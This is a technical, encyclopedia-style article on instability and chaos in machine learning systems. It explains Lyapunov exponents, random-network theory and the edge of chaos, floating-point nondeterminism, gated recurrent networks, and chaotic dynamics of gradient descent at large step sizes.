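# Instability and chaos in machine learning systems

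## What instability and chaos mean for a learned system

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, language models and some recent weather models are examples. Such a system is unstable when a very small change in its input produces a large change in its behaviour. Unpredictable behaviour can come from a system's own dynamics, even without the random element or code fault that people usually suspect. Mathematicians call this chaos. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) traces the first thorough study of it to Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 examined equations for convection in the atmosphere. Whether chaos also explains instability in learned systems depends on what in the system repeats, and for how long.

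Most learned systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, the weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would move if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little way downhill:

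$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(w_t).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. The program repeats this step many times, usually with a new small batch of examples each time. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so training is a map applied repeatedly.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It reads the tokens so far and scores every token that could come next. The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens. Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the top-scoring token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes such a model as running on three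 clocks, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens.

### Where a small change can enter

The simplest case is a small change to the input of a trained network. The weights stay fixed, and one measures how far the output moves after a single pass through the layers. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024) did this for classifiers in *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks* and found the strongest response near the boundary between two classes. Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable, since a classifier has to change its answer somewhere.

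When the output comes back as input, however, a small difference in the state goes through the same network again and again, with no fixed limit on the number of passes. A language model reads the text it has just produced, and a learned controller moves a machine and then receives the machine's new position. A learned weather model can compute the weather for the day after tomorrow from its own forecast for tomorrow.

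In training, the change may be to the starting weights or the dataset, and one compares the two trained networks that result. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) tested an extreme case by changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The resulting variation between trained models was about as large as the variation from other sources, such as a different random start.

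Several learners may also adapt to each other, so what each one learns from depends on what the others do. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), two simulated players, each with 50 possible moves, learned to play games with random payoffs. Under some settings both strategies converged to a fixed point, but over a large range of others they ended in a cycle or in chaotic motion. Sanders, Galla and Farmer found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) that the range of settings that guarantees convergence shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows, at least for games with very many possible moves.

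A result about one of these cases rarely applies to another. For example, a network's output can vary smoothly with its input even if changing a single bit during training would have produced a different network.

### How much a change grows

Take a function $f$, an input $x$ and a small change $\delta$. The sensitivity of $f$ to that change is how far the output moves, which one usually states relative to the size of the change: $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|/|\delta|$. For a smooth function the Jacobian gives this for every small change at once. It is the matrix $J(x)$ with entries $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$, one for each pair of an output and an input, and

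$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

The largest factor by which $J(x)$ can stretch any direction is its largest singular value, written $\sigma_{\max}$.

The Jacobian describes one point. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over a whole region: it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $y$ in the region. The constants of successive layers multiply to give an upper bound for the whole network, so twenty layers with $L=2$ each could stretch a difference about a million times. The true figure can be far lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

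For a map that repeats, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$, the interesting quantity is the average growth per step. The Jacobian of $K$ steps is the product of the $K$ single-step Jacobians, and the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\ln \sigma_{\max}\big(J(x_{K-1})\cdots J(x_1)\,J(x_0)\big).$$

If $\Lambda_K$ approaches a limit as $K$ goes to infinity, that limit is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A positive value means that nearby states separate exponentially, and a negative value means that they converge. Farid notes that a difference of size $\delta$ reaches size one after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\Lambda_K$ steps. A system with many dimensions has a spectrum of exponents, one per direction, but the largest eventually dominates. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains that this happens because a typical displacement has some component along the fastest-growing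 direction.

### A worked example: the logistic map

All of these quantities fit in one line of arithmetic, the logistic map

$$x' = 4x(1-x),$$

where $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Biologists use the general form as a model of a population in successive generations. It contains no random element.

The slope of the map is $4-8x$. Its absolute value reaches 4 at the two ends of the interval, so the Lipschitz constant is 4. The slope is zero at $x=\tfrac12$, and near that point the map shrinks small differences almost to nothing. To find the average rate at which small errors grow, write $x=\sin^2(\pi\theta)$. Since $4\sin^2(\pi\theta)\cos^2(\pi\theta)=\sin^2(2\pi\theta)$, each step of the map doubles $\theta$ and any small error in it. So for almost every starting point the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ per step.

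If we know the starting value to within $10^{-10}$, the error reaches order one after $\ln(10^{10})/\ln 2\approx 33$ steps, and the forecast is useless from then on. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten steps.

Stein and Raidl give a coarser example, in which ten steps of the map take 0.51 to 0.53049 and 0.52 to 0.99577. Both starting points lie near the flat top of the curve, so the first step shrinks the gap from 0.01 to 0.0012. The next few steps each multiply it by nearly four. A growth factor of two per step is a long-run average for infinitesimal differences, and a finite difference can grow or shrink at quite different rates over a few steps. This is why Stein and Raidl do not require a positive exponent for sensitive dependence, only that small differences in the starting state may eventually lead to significantly different behaviour. Their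 definition is reasonable for training runs, which end after a limited number of steps, but it covers much more than chaos.

### Two ways to estimate an exponent

For most systems no substitution like the one above exists, and researchers have to estimate the exponent numerically. One method follows two trajectories. Start them a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, run both for a time $\tau$, and record the new distance $d_1$. Then pull the second trajectory back towards the first until the distance is $d_0$ again, keeping the direction of the separation, and repeat. After $n$ rounds the estimate is

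$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{n\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_0}.$$

The rescaling keeps the two trajectories close enough for the Jacobian to describe their separation well, as Mathiesen and Cvitanović explain in *Lyapunov exponents*. Without it, the distance would soon grow to the size of the region in which the system moves and then stop growing.

The method is easy to run but also easy to get wrong, and an estimate that levels off is only weak evidence that the value is right. *Optimal conditions for the numerical calculation of the largest Lyapunov exponent* (Dubeibe and Bermúdez-Almanza, 2013) applied the method to four standard chaotic systems. With arbitrary settings, the estimates levelled off in long runs, but at different values for different integration methods. Rescaling the distance too often accumulates rounding error, while rescaling it too rarely lets it saturate. Even with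 settings chosen by the paper's criteria, the method gave about 0.13 for one of the four, the Rössler system, whose accepted exponent is 0.09.

The other method follows a single trajectory and multiplies a set of perpendicular direction vectors by the Jacobian at each step. Without correction, these vectors would grow enormously and all turn towards the direction of fastest growth, so the program makes them perpendicular and of unit length again at intervals. It then adds up the logarithms of the stretching factors and divides by the total time to get the exponents. Venturi, in the lecture notes *Lyapunov exponents*, obtained 0.901, 0.001 and −14.566 in this way for Lorenz's three equations. The same procedure returned 0.000345 for the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a regular cycle and whose largest exponent is exactly zero, so a very small positive estimate is not a sign of chaos.

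In Dubeibe and Bermúdez-Almanza's comparison, the Jacobian method came within about two per cent of the accepted value for all four systems. It is the natural choice for one pass through a modest network, but it is awkward for training, because the Jacobian of each training step has $10^{18}$ entries when the network has a billion weights. A program can still compute the effect of that matrix on a single direction, but running two copies of the training and comparing them is simpler.

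### Why large sensitivity is not yet chaos

A ball on the ridge of a roof is very sensitive to its starting position, which decides the side it rolls down, but nothing more happens after that. The map $x'=2x$ has exponent $\ln 2$, the same as the logistic map, but its values grow towards infinity and are easy to predict. The logistic map itself, started at exactly $x=\tfrac34$, stays there forever. The slope at that point is −2, so the exponent is again $\ln 2$, and the motion is bounded, but it consists of one repeated point.

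Each example lacks a property that chaos requires. Chaos is bounded, deterministic behaviour over unlimited repetition, in which nearby states separate exponentially on average and the motion does not settle into a repeating cycle. States can separate this way and remain bounded because, as Venturi explains, the dynamics stretch small differences and then fold widely separated states back together. The logistic map does this at every step by stretching the interval and folding it over at the midpoint.

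Chaos in this sense rules out only long-term forecasts of the exact state. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026), for example, gives exact long-run averages of payoffs and costs for learners whose moment-to-moment strategies are chaotic.

Definitions of chaos differ. Dubeibe and Bermúdez-Almanza call any system with a positive exponent chaotic, but Venturi also requires bounded motion. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020), a study of learning in games, uses a definition that counts separation only while the trajectories stay inside a chosen region.

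A single pass through a network cannot meet the strict definition of chaos, which concerns long-run behavior. Farid puts the depth of transformers, the networks behind current language models, at between 6 and about 100 layers, which is too few for a long run. The layers also have different weights, as Storm and colleagues point out, so the pass does not repeat one fixed map. If a tiny change of input produces an enormous change of output, the Jacobian or the Lipschitz constant describes that sensitivity. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent computed across the layers is also useful, but a positive value does not make the network chaotic.

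A more general obstacle applies to every digital computer. A deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and it then repeats the same sequence forever. The logistic map shows this quickly if every result is rounded to two decimals. Starting from 0.30, the values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00 and 0, and they then stay at 0. Strictly speaking, therefore, no program is chaotic, including simulations of Lorenz's equations.

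How much this matters depends on how many states there are. A billion 16-bit weights have $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so no training run will last long enough to be forced to repeat one. In text generation, a model that reads only the last $n$ tokens, from a vocabulary of $V$, has at most $V^n$ contexts, so endless greedy decoding must eventually loop. That bound is also astronomically large, but language models under greedy decoding often start repeating a phrase long before they reach it.

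The literature on learned systems often uses "chaos" to describe behavior over a finite time. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports an average exponent of about 0.68, measured during a phase of exponential separation that lasted for roughly the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data). This shows fast separation during that phase, but not what would happen in a run without end. *The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), also describes an early phase as "chaotic". In its experiments, changing a single weight near the start reliably led to a different trained network, but the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially. By the definition above, this demonstrates strong sensitivity but not chaos.

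### Rounding error, nondeterminism and randomness

In a perfectly repeatable system a small difference has to come from outside. On a real computer the arithmetic supplies one. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round the result of nearly every operation, and this rounding error depends on the order of the operations. The company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a short example. In ordinary arithmetic $(a+b)+c$ equals $a+(b+c)$. On a computer,

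$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0, \qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1 .$$

The 0.1 vanishes in the left-hand sum because a number as large as $10^{20}$ has no digits left for tenths. The company also added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in thousands of shuffled orders and got 102 different answers, all at most about $10^{-16}$ in magnitude.

Neural networks consist largely of long sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics chip may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other, so their results differ in the last digits. They therefore distinguish determinism, which is getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which is getting the same result bit for bit on different hardware. A training run can be deterministic on one chip and still give a different result from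 an identical run on other hardware.

Randomness is different from instability and chaos. A program is random when it deliberately draws random numbers, to choose the starting weights or the next token, and on a given machine a fixed seed makes those draws repeatable. Nondeterminism means that a user gets different results from what looks like the same request, which can happen without any random draw. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip a thousand times and got identical bits every time. Users of language-model services still get different answers with greedy decoding, because changes in server load alter how the chip groups its sums.

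Sensitivity is independent of both randomness and nondeterminism. The logistic map is highly sensitive even though it is deterministic. A thermostat in a draughty room is subject to random disturbances, but it has low sensitivity because it corrects each one. Nondeterminism can have a large effect in a sensitive system. A rounding difference of $10^{-16}$ in the logistic map grows to order one after 53 steps, whereas a system with a negative Lyapunov exponent would shrink it. An experiment on real training has to separate sensitivity from noise. Kwok and colleagues did this by training two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order, with every other source of noise fixed. They changed the weights of one copy only once, so any further separation between the copies had to come from the training procedure.

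## Theory of random networks: when layers amplify small differences

Networks with random weights are the easiest to analyse, because an average over many random numbers is predictable even when the numbers are not. In 1988 Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers used this to find the point at which a large random network becomes chaotic. Their network is recurrent, which means that its units feed back into one another. Each of the $N$ units has an input $h_i$ that decays by itself and receives signals from the other units:

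$$\tau\,\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(h_j).$$

The function $\tanh$ is S-shaped, with slope 1 at zero, and levels off at −1 and 1. The couplings $J_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $g/\sqrt N$, where $g$ is the gain.

A silent network, with every $h_i=0$, stays silent. Near silence $\tanh(h)\approx h$, so a small disturbance grows if the matrix $J$ has an eigenvalue (its multiplying factor along a special direction) with real part above 1. The eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind fill a disc of radius $g$, so silence is stable for $g<1$ and unstable for $g>1$. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed that, as the number of units goes to infinity, the activity is chaotic in the strict sense for every gain above 1, rather than settling into another resting state or a cycle.

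Chaos sets in gradually above the transition. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) show in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* that the largest exponent just above the transition is about $(g-1)^2/2$ per time constant $\tau$. At $g=1.2$ that is 0.02, so a small difference takes about 35 time constants to double. This gradual onset depends on the shape of $\tanh$, which is steepest at zero. Pazó (2024) showed in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* that for S-shaped functions whose slope has a local minimum at zero, chaos appears suddenly, with an exponent already well above zero.

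When Engelken and colleagues drove the units with fluctuating outside signals, the largest exponent fell as the signals became stronger, and strong enough signals removed the chaos. One reason is that a strong signal pushes many units onto the flat parts of $\tanh$, where a small difference in $h$ hardly changes the output.

### From a feedback loop to a stack of layers

A recurrent network that updates in discrete steps does the same computation as a deep stack of layers that all share one set of weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed the ordinary case, where each layer has its own random weights:

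$$z_i^{l+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^{l}) + b_i .$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. The weights $W_{ij}$ and the constants $b_i$, called biases, are Gaussian with mean zero. The weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$.

Start with the size of the signal, measured by the mean square $q_l$ of the values $z_i^l$. Given the values in one layer, each value in the next is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, and so is itself Gaussian. Its variance is $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean of $\phi(z_j)^2$ over the units, plus $\sigma_b^2$. In a very wide layer the mean over units equals the expected value, so

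$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. For $\tanh$, the size settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers.

Now send two inputs through the same network and follow their correlation $c_l$, which is 1 when they are identical. Once both signals have size $q^*$, the same argument applied to the product of the two signals gives

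$$c_{l+1} = \frac{1}{q^*}\Big(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2\Big),$$

with $u_1=\sqrt{q^*}\,z_1$ and $u_2=\sqrt{q^*}\,\big(c_l z_1+\sqrt{1-c_l^2}\,z_2\big)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If $c_l=1$, then $u_1=u_2$ and the right-hand side is also 1: identical inputs stay identical, as they must.

What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of this recursion at $c=1$, and there is a short way to find it. Let $\delta_j$ be the small difference between the two signals at unit $j$. After the nonlinear function it is about $\phi'(z_j)\,\delta_j$. The next layer mixes these differences with random weights, and the biases cancel because both inputs meet the same ones. The mean squared difference in the next layer is therefore $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean of $\phi'(z_j)^2\delta_j^2$. In a wide layer $\delta_j$ is almost independent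 of $z_j$, so this mean splits into a product, and the squared distance $d^2$ obeys

$$d_{l+1}^2 = \chi\, d_l^2, \qquad \chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

Since $d^2$ is proportional to $1-c$, the factor $\chi$ is also the slope we wanted.

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike with depth. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in its chaotic phase, and close inputs separate until their correlation falls to a fixed value. The boundary $\chi=1$ is called the "edge of chaos". For $\tanh$ without biases, it lies at $\sigma_w^2=1$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is 1 for half of the units and 0 for the rest. This gives $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$, which puts the boundary at $\sigma_w^2=2$.

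If $\chi=1.1$, the squared distance between two close inputs grows by a factor of $1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$ over 100 layers, so the distance itself grows by a factor of about 117. The exponent is $\tfrac12\ln 1.1\approx 0.048$ per layer. These figures hold only while the difference is small enough for the linear approximation. If the squared distance starts at a millionth of $q^*$, it reaches 1.4 per cent of $q^*$ after 100 layers and can continue growing at this rate for at most about 50 more layers. With $\chi=0.9$, the distance would shrink about 194-fold over 100 layers.

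Poole and colleagues call the growth "transient chaos" because it stops at the last layer. Strictly, it is sensitivity to small differences rather than chaos, and the term "chaotic phase" comes from the theory of recurrent networks.

### Why deep networks start near the boundary

Training sends an error signal backwards through the same layers to compute the gradient. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, found that the mean squared gradient also changes by the factor $\chi$ at each layer. In a 100-layer network with $\chi=1.1$, it is about 13,800 times larger at the first layer than at the last. With $\chi=0.9$, it is about 38,000 times smaller. This makes it hard to find one step size that suits both ends of the network. The derivation assumes that the backward pass uses fresh random weights. This is false, but in random networks with 240 layers of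 300 units, the gradients on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, still grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

Training also works only if the last layer retains some information about which inputs resemble each other. In the ordered phase, the difference $1-c$ shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $-1/\ln\chi$ layers, which is about 9.5 layers when $\chi=0.9$. The chaotic phase has a similar depth scale, over which the correlation stops depending on its starting value. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with many initial weight variances. Training worked up to a depth of roughly six times this scale, or 57 layers when $\chi=0.9$. The limit was about the same for two image datasets, two training algorithms and different lengths of training. The factor of six is empirical, but the theory explains why the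 limit disappears at the boundary between the phases, where the depth scale is infinite.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of units during training, removes the boundary. Two copies of one input pass through different selections of units and drift apart, so $c=1$ is no longer a fixed point and the depth scale is finite everywhere. Dropping one unit in a hundred limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that even without dropout, for functions like ReLU, inputs at the boundary lose all their differences in the limit of infinite depth, though polynomially instead of exponentially.

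Real layers also have finite width, so the growth factor varies from layer to layer. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates the effect with layers that multiply the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks stays constant, but in most networks it shrinks by about one per cent every two layers, since $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. The average stays constant because a few networks have many more factors of 1.1 than of 0.9. A typical network placed on the theoretical boundary is therefore in the ordered phase. With $\tanh$ and 64 units per layer, its squared distance falls about 14-fold over 100 layers. To compensate, the weight variance has to rise by about $8/N$ at a bias variance of 0.05.

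Caesar also tested how much the starting point matters by training a hundred $\tanh$ networks on MNIST from each of several starting rules. The default variance in the software library PyTorch, 1/3, gave only 11 per cent accuracy even at 32 layers, the same as always guessing one digit. This is expected, because $\chi$ is then at most 1/3 and 32 layers shrink squared differences by a factor of at least $10^{15}$. The other rules all reached about 94 or 95 per cent at that depth. At 96 layers, a common rule with $\sigma_w^2=1$ and no biases averaged 71 per cent. Networks on the infinite-width boundary, at a point chosen to suit the depth, averaged 89 per cent, and those with the finite-width correction averaged 90, a difference within the error. These results are good evidence for starting near the boundary, but little evidence that the finite-width correction improves accuracy. The rule that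 averaged 71 per cent also lies on the infinite-width boundary, at the end where the network is almost linear, so the position along the boundary matters too.

### Residual connections, normalization and gates

Most deep networks in use rely on more than a finely tuned variance. With a residual connection, a layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it. The input carries a difference forward unchanged, so the difference no longer has to pass through every layer's weights. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) credits earlier theory with showing that such connections turn exponential growth or decay into polynomial growth or decay.

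Suppose, for example, that each layer rescales a copy of the signal to a fixed size, computes a random update from the copy and adds the update to the original signal. The updates have equal size, so the mean square of the signal after $l$ layers is proportional to $l$. The rescaling therefore divides the squared distance between two signals by an amount proportional to $l$. If the update preserves relative distances, the next layer multiplies the squared distance by only $1+1/l$. Over 100 layers these factors multiply to 101, whereas a constant factor of 2 per layer would give about $10^{30}$.

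The rescaling step is normalization, and it has a stabilizing effect of its own. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied it in self-attention, the part of a transformer that updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the others. They ran one attention layer repeatedly on its own output, adding the original input each time and then normalizing. If every token's vector has length at least $R$ before normalization, the Jacobian $J$ of one round satisfies

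$$\sigma_{\max}(J) \le \frac{\gamma}{R}\,\big(1+s\,\sigma_{\max}(J_{\text{att}})\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest of the layer's learned scale factors, $s$ is the size of the update and $J_{\text{att}}$ is the Jacobian of attention alone. Normalization divides a long vector by a large number, and it divides the differences between long vectors by the same number.

In models trained to solve Sudoku puzzles, normalization brought the largest exponents close to zero, and only models with normalization reached high accuracy. The best had a largest exponent of about 0.1 per round, at which small differences grow about fivefold over the 16 rounds used in training. Because the rounds repeat one fixed map, such a model could in principle be chaotic, and Tomihari and Karakida saw nearby states separate. Models built so that every round lowers an energy function had negative exponents and did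 worse. This correlation doesn't establish that an exponent near zero makes a model accurate, but there is some support from a training penalty that kept the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1 and improved accuracy. The models lacked several parts of a practical transformer, including its feed-forward blocks.

Recurrent networks often use gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step to set how much of its old state it keeps and how much new input it admits. The best-known gated design is the LSTM (long short-term memory). According to *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020), gates can hold a random network in a marginally stable state, where it retains information for a long time without fine-tuning. Gated networks can still be chaotic, however. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) ran a two-unit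 LSTM with random weights and no input from 100,000 starting states, all within $10^{-7}$ of one another in each coordinate. After 200 steps, the states had spread over the entire region in which the network moves.

They then proposed a simpler gated network that cannot do this:

$$h_t = k_t\,\tanh(h_{t-1}) + a_t\,\tanh(Wx_t).$$

The multiplication is unit by unit, $x_t$ is the input, and the gates $k_t$ and $a_t$ depend on both the input and the old state. Without input, the second term is zero. The state then stays between −1 and 1, which keeps every component of $k_t$ below some fixed number $\kappa<1$. Since $|\tanh(h)|\le|h|$, each step multiplies the magnitude of every unit's value by at most $\kappa$, so the state goes to zero from any starting point.

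This barely reduced the network's performance. On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, its perplexity was 106.3, compared with 105.1 for an LSTM of equal size. Perplexity expresses the uncertainty of a model's predictions as a rough number of equally likely words, so lower is better. The LSTM's capacity for chaos therefore cannot explain its success at this task.

The proof covers a network without input, but a user would also want two copies that receive the same input to converge. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the design does not guarantee this. They proved convergence under an extra condition on the weights, but their trained networks consistently violated it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the copies may still converge. A small change to the design, making the gates depend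 only on the layer's input, guarantees convergence. In a single layer, two copies with the same input then have the same gates, so the input terms cancel and the remaining difference shrinks at every step. De Carli and colleagues proved convergence for stacks of such layers too, whatever the weights.

### What still holds after training

The factor $\chi$ is calculated by assuming independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. The successful tests on gradients and trainable depth examined how the random starting weights affect what training can do, so they don't establish how sensitive the trained network is.

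Engelken and colleagues measured Lyapunov exponents directly in trained recurrent networks. They took a chaotic random network of 200 units with gain 1.5 and trained it to produce a sine wave, keeping the random couplings and adding only a feedback loop through the output. After training, the network ran in a regular cycle and its largest exponent was zero, although the gain of the random part was still well above 1. The gain alone therefore does not predict whether a trained network is chaotic. On a harder task, three training methods left networks with different exponents. Engelken and colleagues also warn that a network may not recover from a larger disturbance even if infinitesimally close states converge.

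Input also seems to suppress chaos in trained networks. Laurent and von Brecht trained an LSTM with 228 units on the Penn Treebank and then cut off its input. Two nearly equal states separated, and the motion was irregular. When the network read real text, even states that began far apart converged after about 70 steps.

Training can also move a network across the boundary. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, describes an LSTM whose weights grew during training, which moved it between order and chaos several times. Its error on held-out data was lowest at the first crossing into chaos. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that networks work best near the boundary.

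The theory has been tested less on trained layered networks, and there are reasons to expect it to fail there. In a very wide random network, all inputs soon have the same growth factor, but the trained classifiers that Storm and colleagues studied responded most strongly near the boundary between classes. Farid found that training language models made each layer stretch differences more, while the directions stretched by successive layers became less aligned. Growth per layer therefore becomes a poorer guide to growth over the whole pass.

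## Proofs that learning rules can become chaotic

The theory of random networks follows a signal through fixed weights, whereas training changes the weights. Gradient descent on the whole dataset with a constant step size $\eta$ applies the same map to the weights at every step. In principle this map can be applied indefinitely, so it can be chaotic in the strict sense, and mathematicians have proved that it is for some simple losses.

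### The stability limit

Suppose that near a minimum the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature (the second derivative). The gradient is $\lambda w$, and each step subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient, so

$$w' = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w .$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $|1-\eta\lambda|<1$, which means $\eta<2/\lambda$. With a larger step, each update jumps past the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. The same limit applies to a network with many weights, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Researchers call this eigenvalue the sharpness.

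A quadratic loss cannot produce chaos, because a weight that moves away from the minimum keeps going to infinity. Chaos requires curvature that varies, so that the update can both stretch small differences between weights and bring distant weights back.

One weight is enough for this. The loss $(w^2-1)^2/4$ has minima at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. Its gradient is $w^3-w$, so the update is

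$$w' = w(1+\eta) - \eta w^3 .$$

The curvature is $3w^2-1$, which equals 2 at both minima, so the stability limit is $\eta=1$. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) shows that for $\eta$ up to 2, both below and above this limit, almost every starting point with $|w|<\sqrt{1+2/\eta}$ stays bounded, and starting points farther out diverge.

| Step size $\eta$ | Behaviour of the weight |
|---|---|
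| up to 0.828 | converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | converges, but the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | settles into a cycle of two values |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | settles into a cycle of 4, 8, 16 or more values |
| 1.302 to 2 | chaos, interrupted by ranges with stable cycles |
| above 2 | diverges from almost every start |

At $\eta=1$ the slope of the map at each minimum, $1-2\eta$, passes −1. The minimum becomes unstable, and a stable cycle with one value on each side of the minimum replaces it. Each later period doubling also happens when the existing cycle loses stability. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found such doublings in a language model that reads its own continuous output.

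At $\eta=2$ the map has an exact solution. Write $w=\sqrt2\cos\theta$. Then

$$w' = 3w-2w^3 = -\sqrt2\,(4\cos^3\theta-3\cos\theta) = -\sqrt2\cos 3\theta .$$

Each step triples any small error in $\theta$, so the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for almost every start between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. An error of $10^{-10}$ in the starting weight grows to order one after about 21 steps. The training rule is deterministic and meets the strict definition of chaos.

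### Models with more weights

The same cubic map governs some less artificial problems. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies quadratic regression, which includes two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs and whose output layer stays fixed. If the training examples are orthogonal, the error follows the map above in the coordinate $z=\eta(w^2-1)$. The paper proves that training passes through five phases as the step size grows: monotonic, catapult (convergence with temporary rises in the error), periodic, chaotic and divergent. Simulations with non-orthogonal examples showed the same five phases.

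They call the phase chaotic when the map has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of irregular trajectories. They also proved that if the map has a stable cycle, runs from almost every starting point end in a cycle, so a run in the chaotic phase may not look chaotic.

Hofmann extends the analysis to deep models, the simplest of which is a chain of $2n$ layers that each multiply their input by one number, trained so that the product of these numbers is 1. If all the numbers equal $w$, the loss is proportional to $(w^{2n}-1)^2$ and the stability limit is $\eta=1/n$. Deeper chains therefore need smaller steps, but depth otherwise changes little. In a very deep chain, the two-cycle becomes unstable at about 1.25 times the limit and the doublings end at about 1.33 times it, compared with 1.24 and 1.30 for the quartic loss. In all these models, the stability limit is the first bifurcation,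 a threshold at which the type of long-run motion changes, and training continues beyond it in an orderly cycle.

A step size slightly above the stability limit can even speed up training. In a wide linear network whose layers start out aligned with the target, each component of the target has its own limit on the step size, and the strongest component has the lowest limit. For two components with strengths in the ratio 2 to 1, the best step size below both limits reduces the slowest error to 33 per cent of its previous value at each step. A step size 12 per cent above the lower limit reduces it to 12 per cent, but the stronger component then approaches a two-cycle instead of its minimum.

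Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent can be unpredictable in a different way. The task is to find two vectors whose inner product equals a given number, which has infinitely many solutions. For almost every start, they give the exact step size above which training fails. At that step size, any neighbourhood of the start, however small, contains starts that lead to solutions of every possible size and others that end at a saddle point. If the loss also penalizes large weights, the boundary between starts that converge and starts that diverge becomes fractal, with detail at every scale. Without the penalty, almost every start inside the boundary converges to a fixed point, so a typical run there is not chaotic, but nobody could predict which fixed point it reaches from an imprecise starting value.

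### The edge of stability

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that real networks trained on the full dataset with a constant step size move to the stability limit by themselves. The sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, as Farid describes, and then hovered near that value, while the loss kept falling despite temporary rises. This regime is called the edge of stability. The quadratic calculation cannot explain it, because it predicts divergence as soon as the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$.

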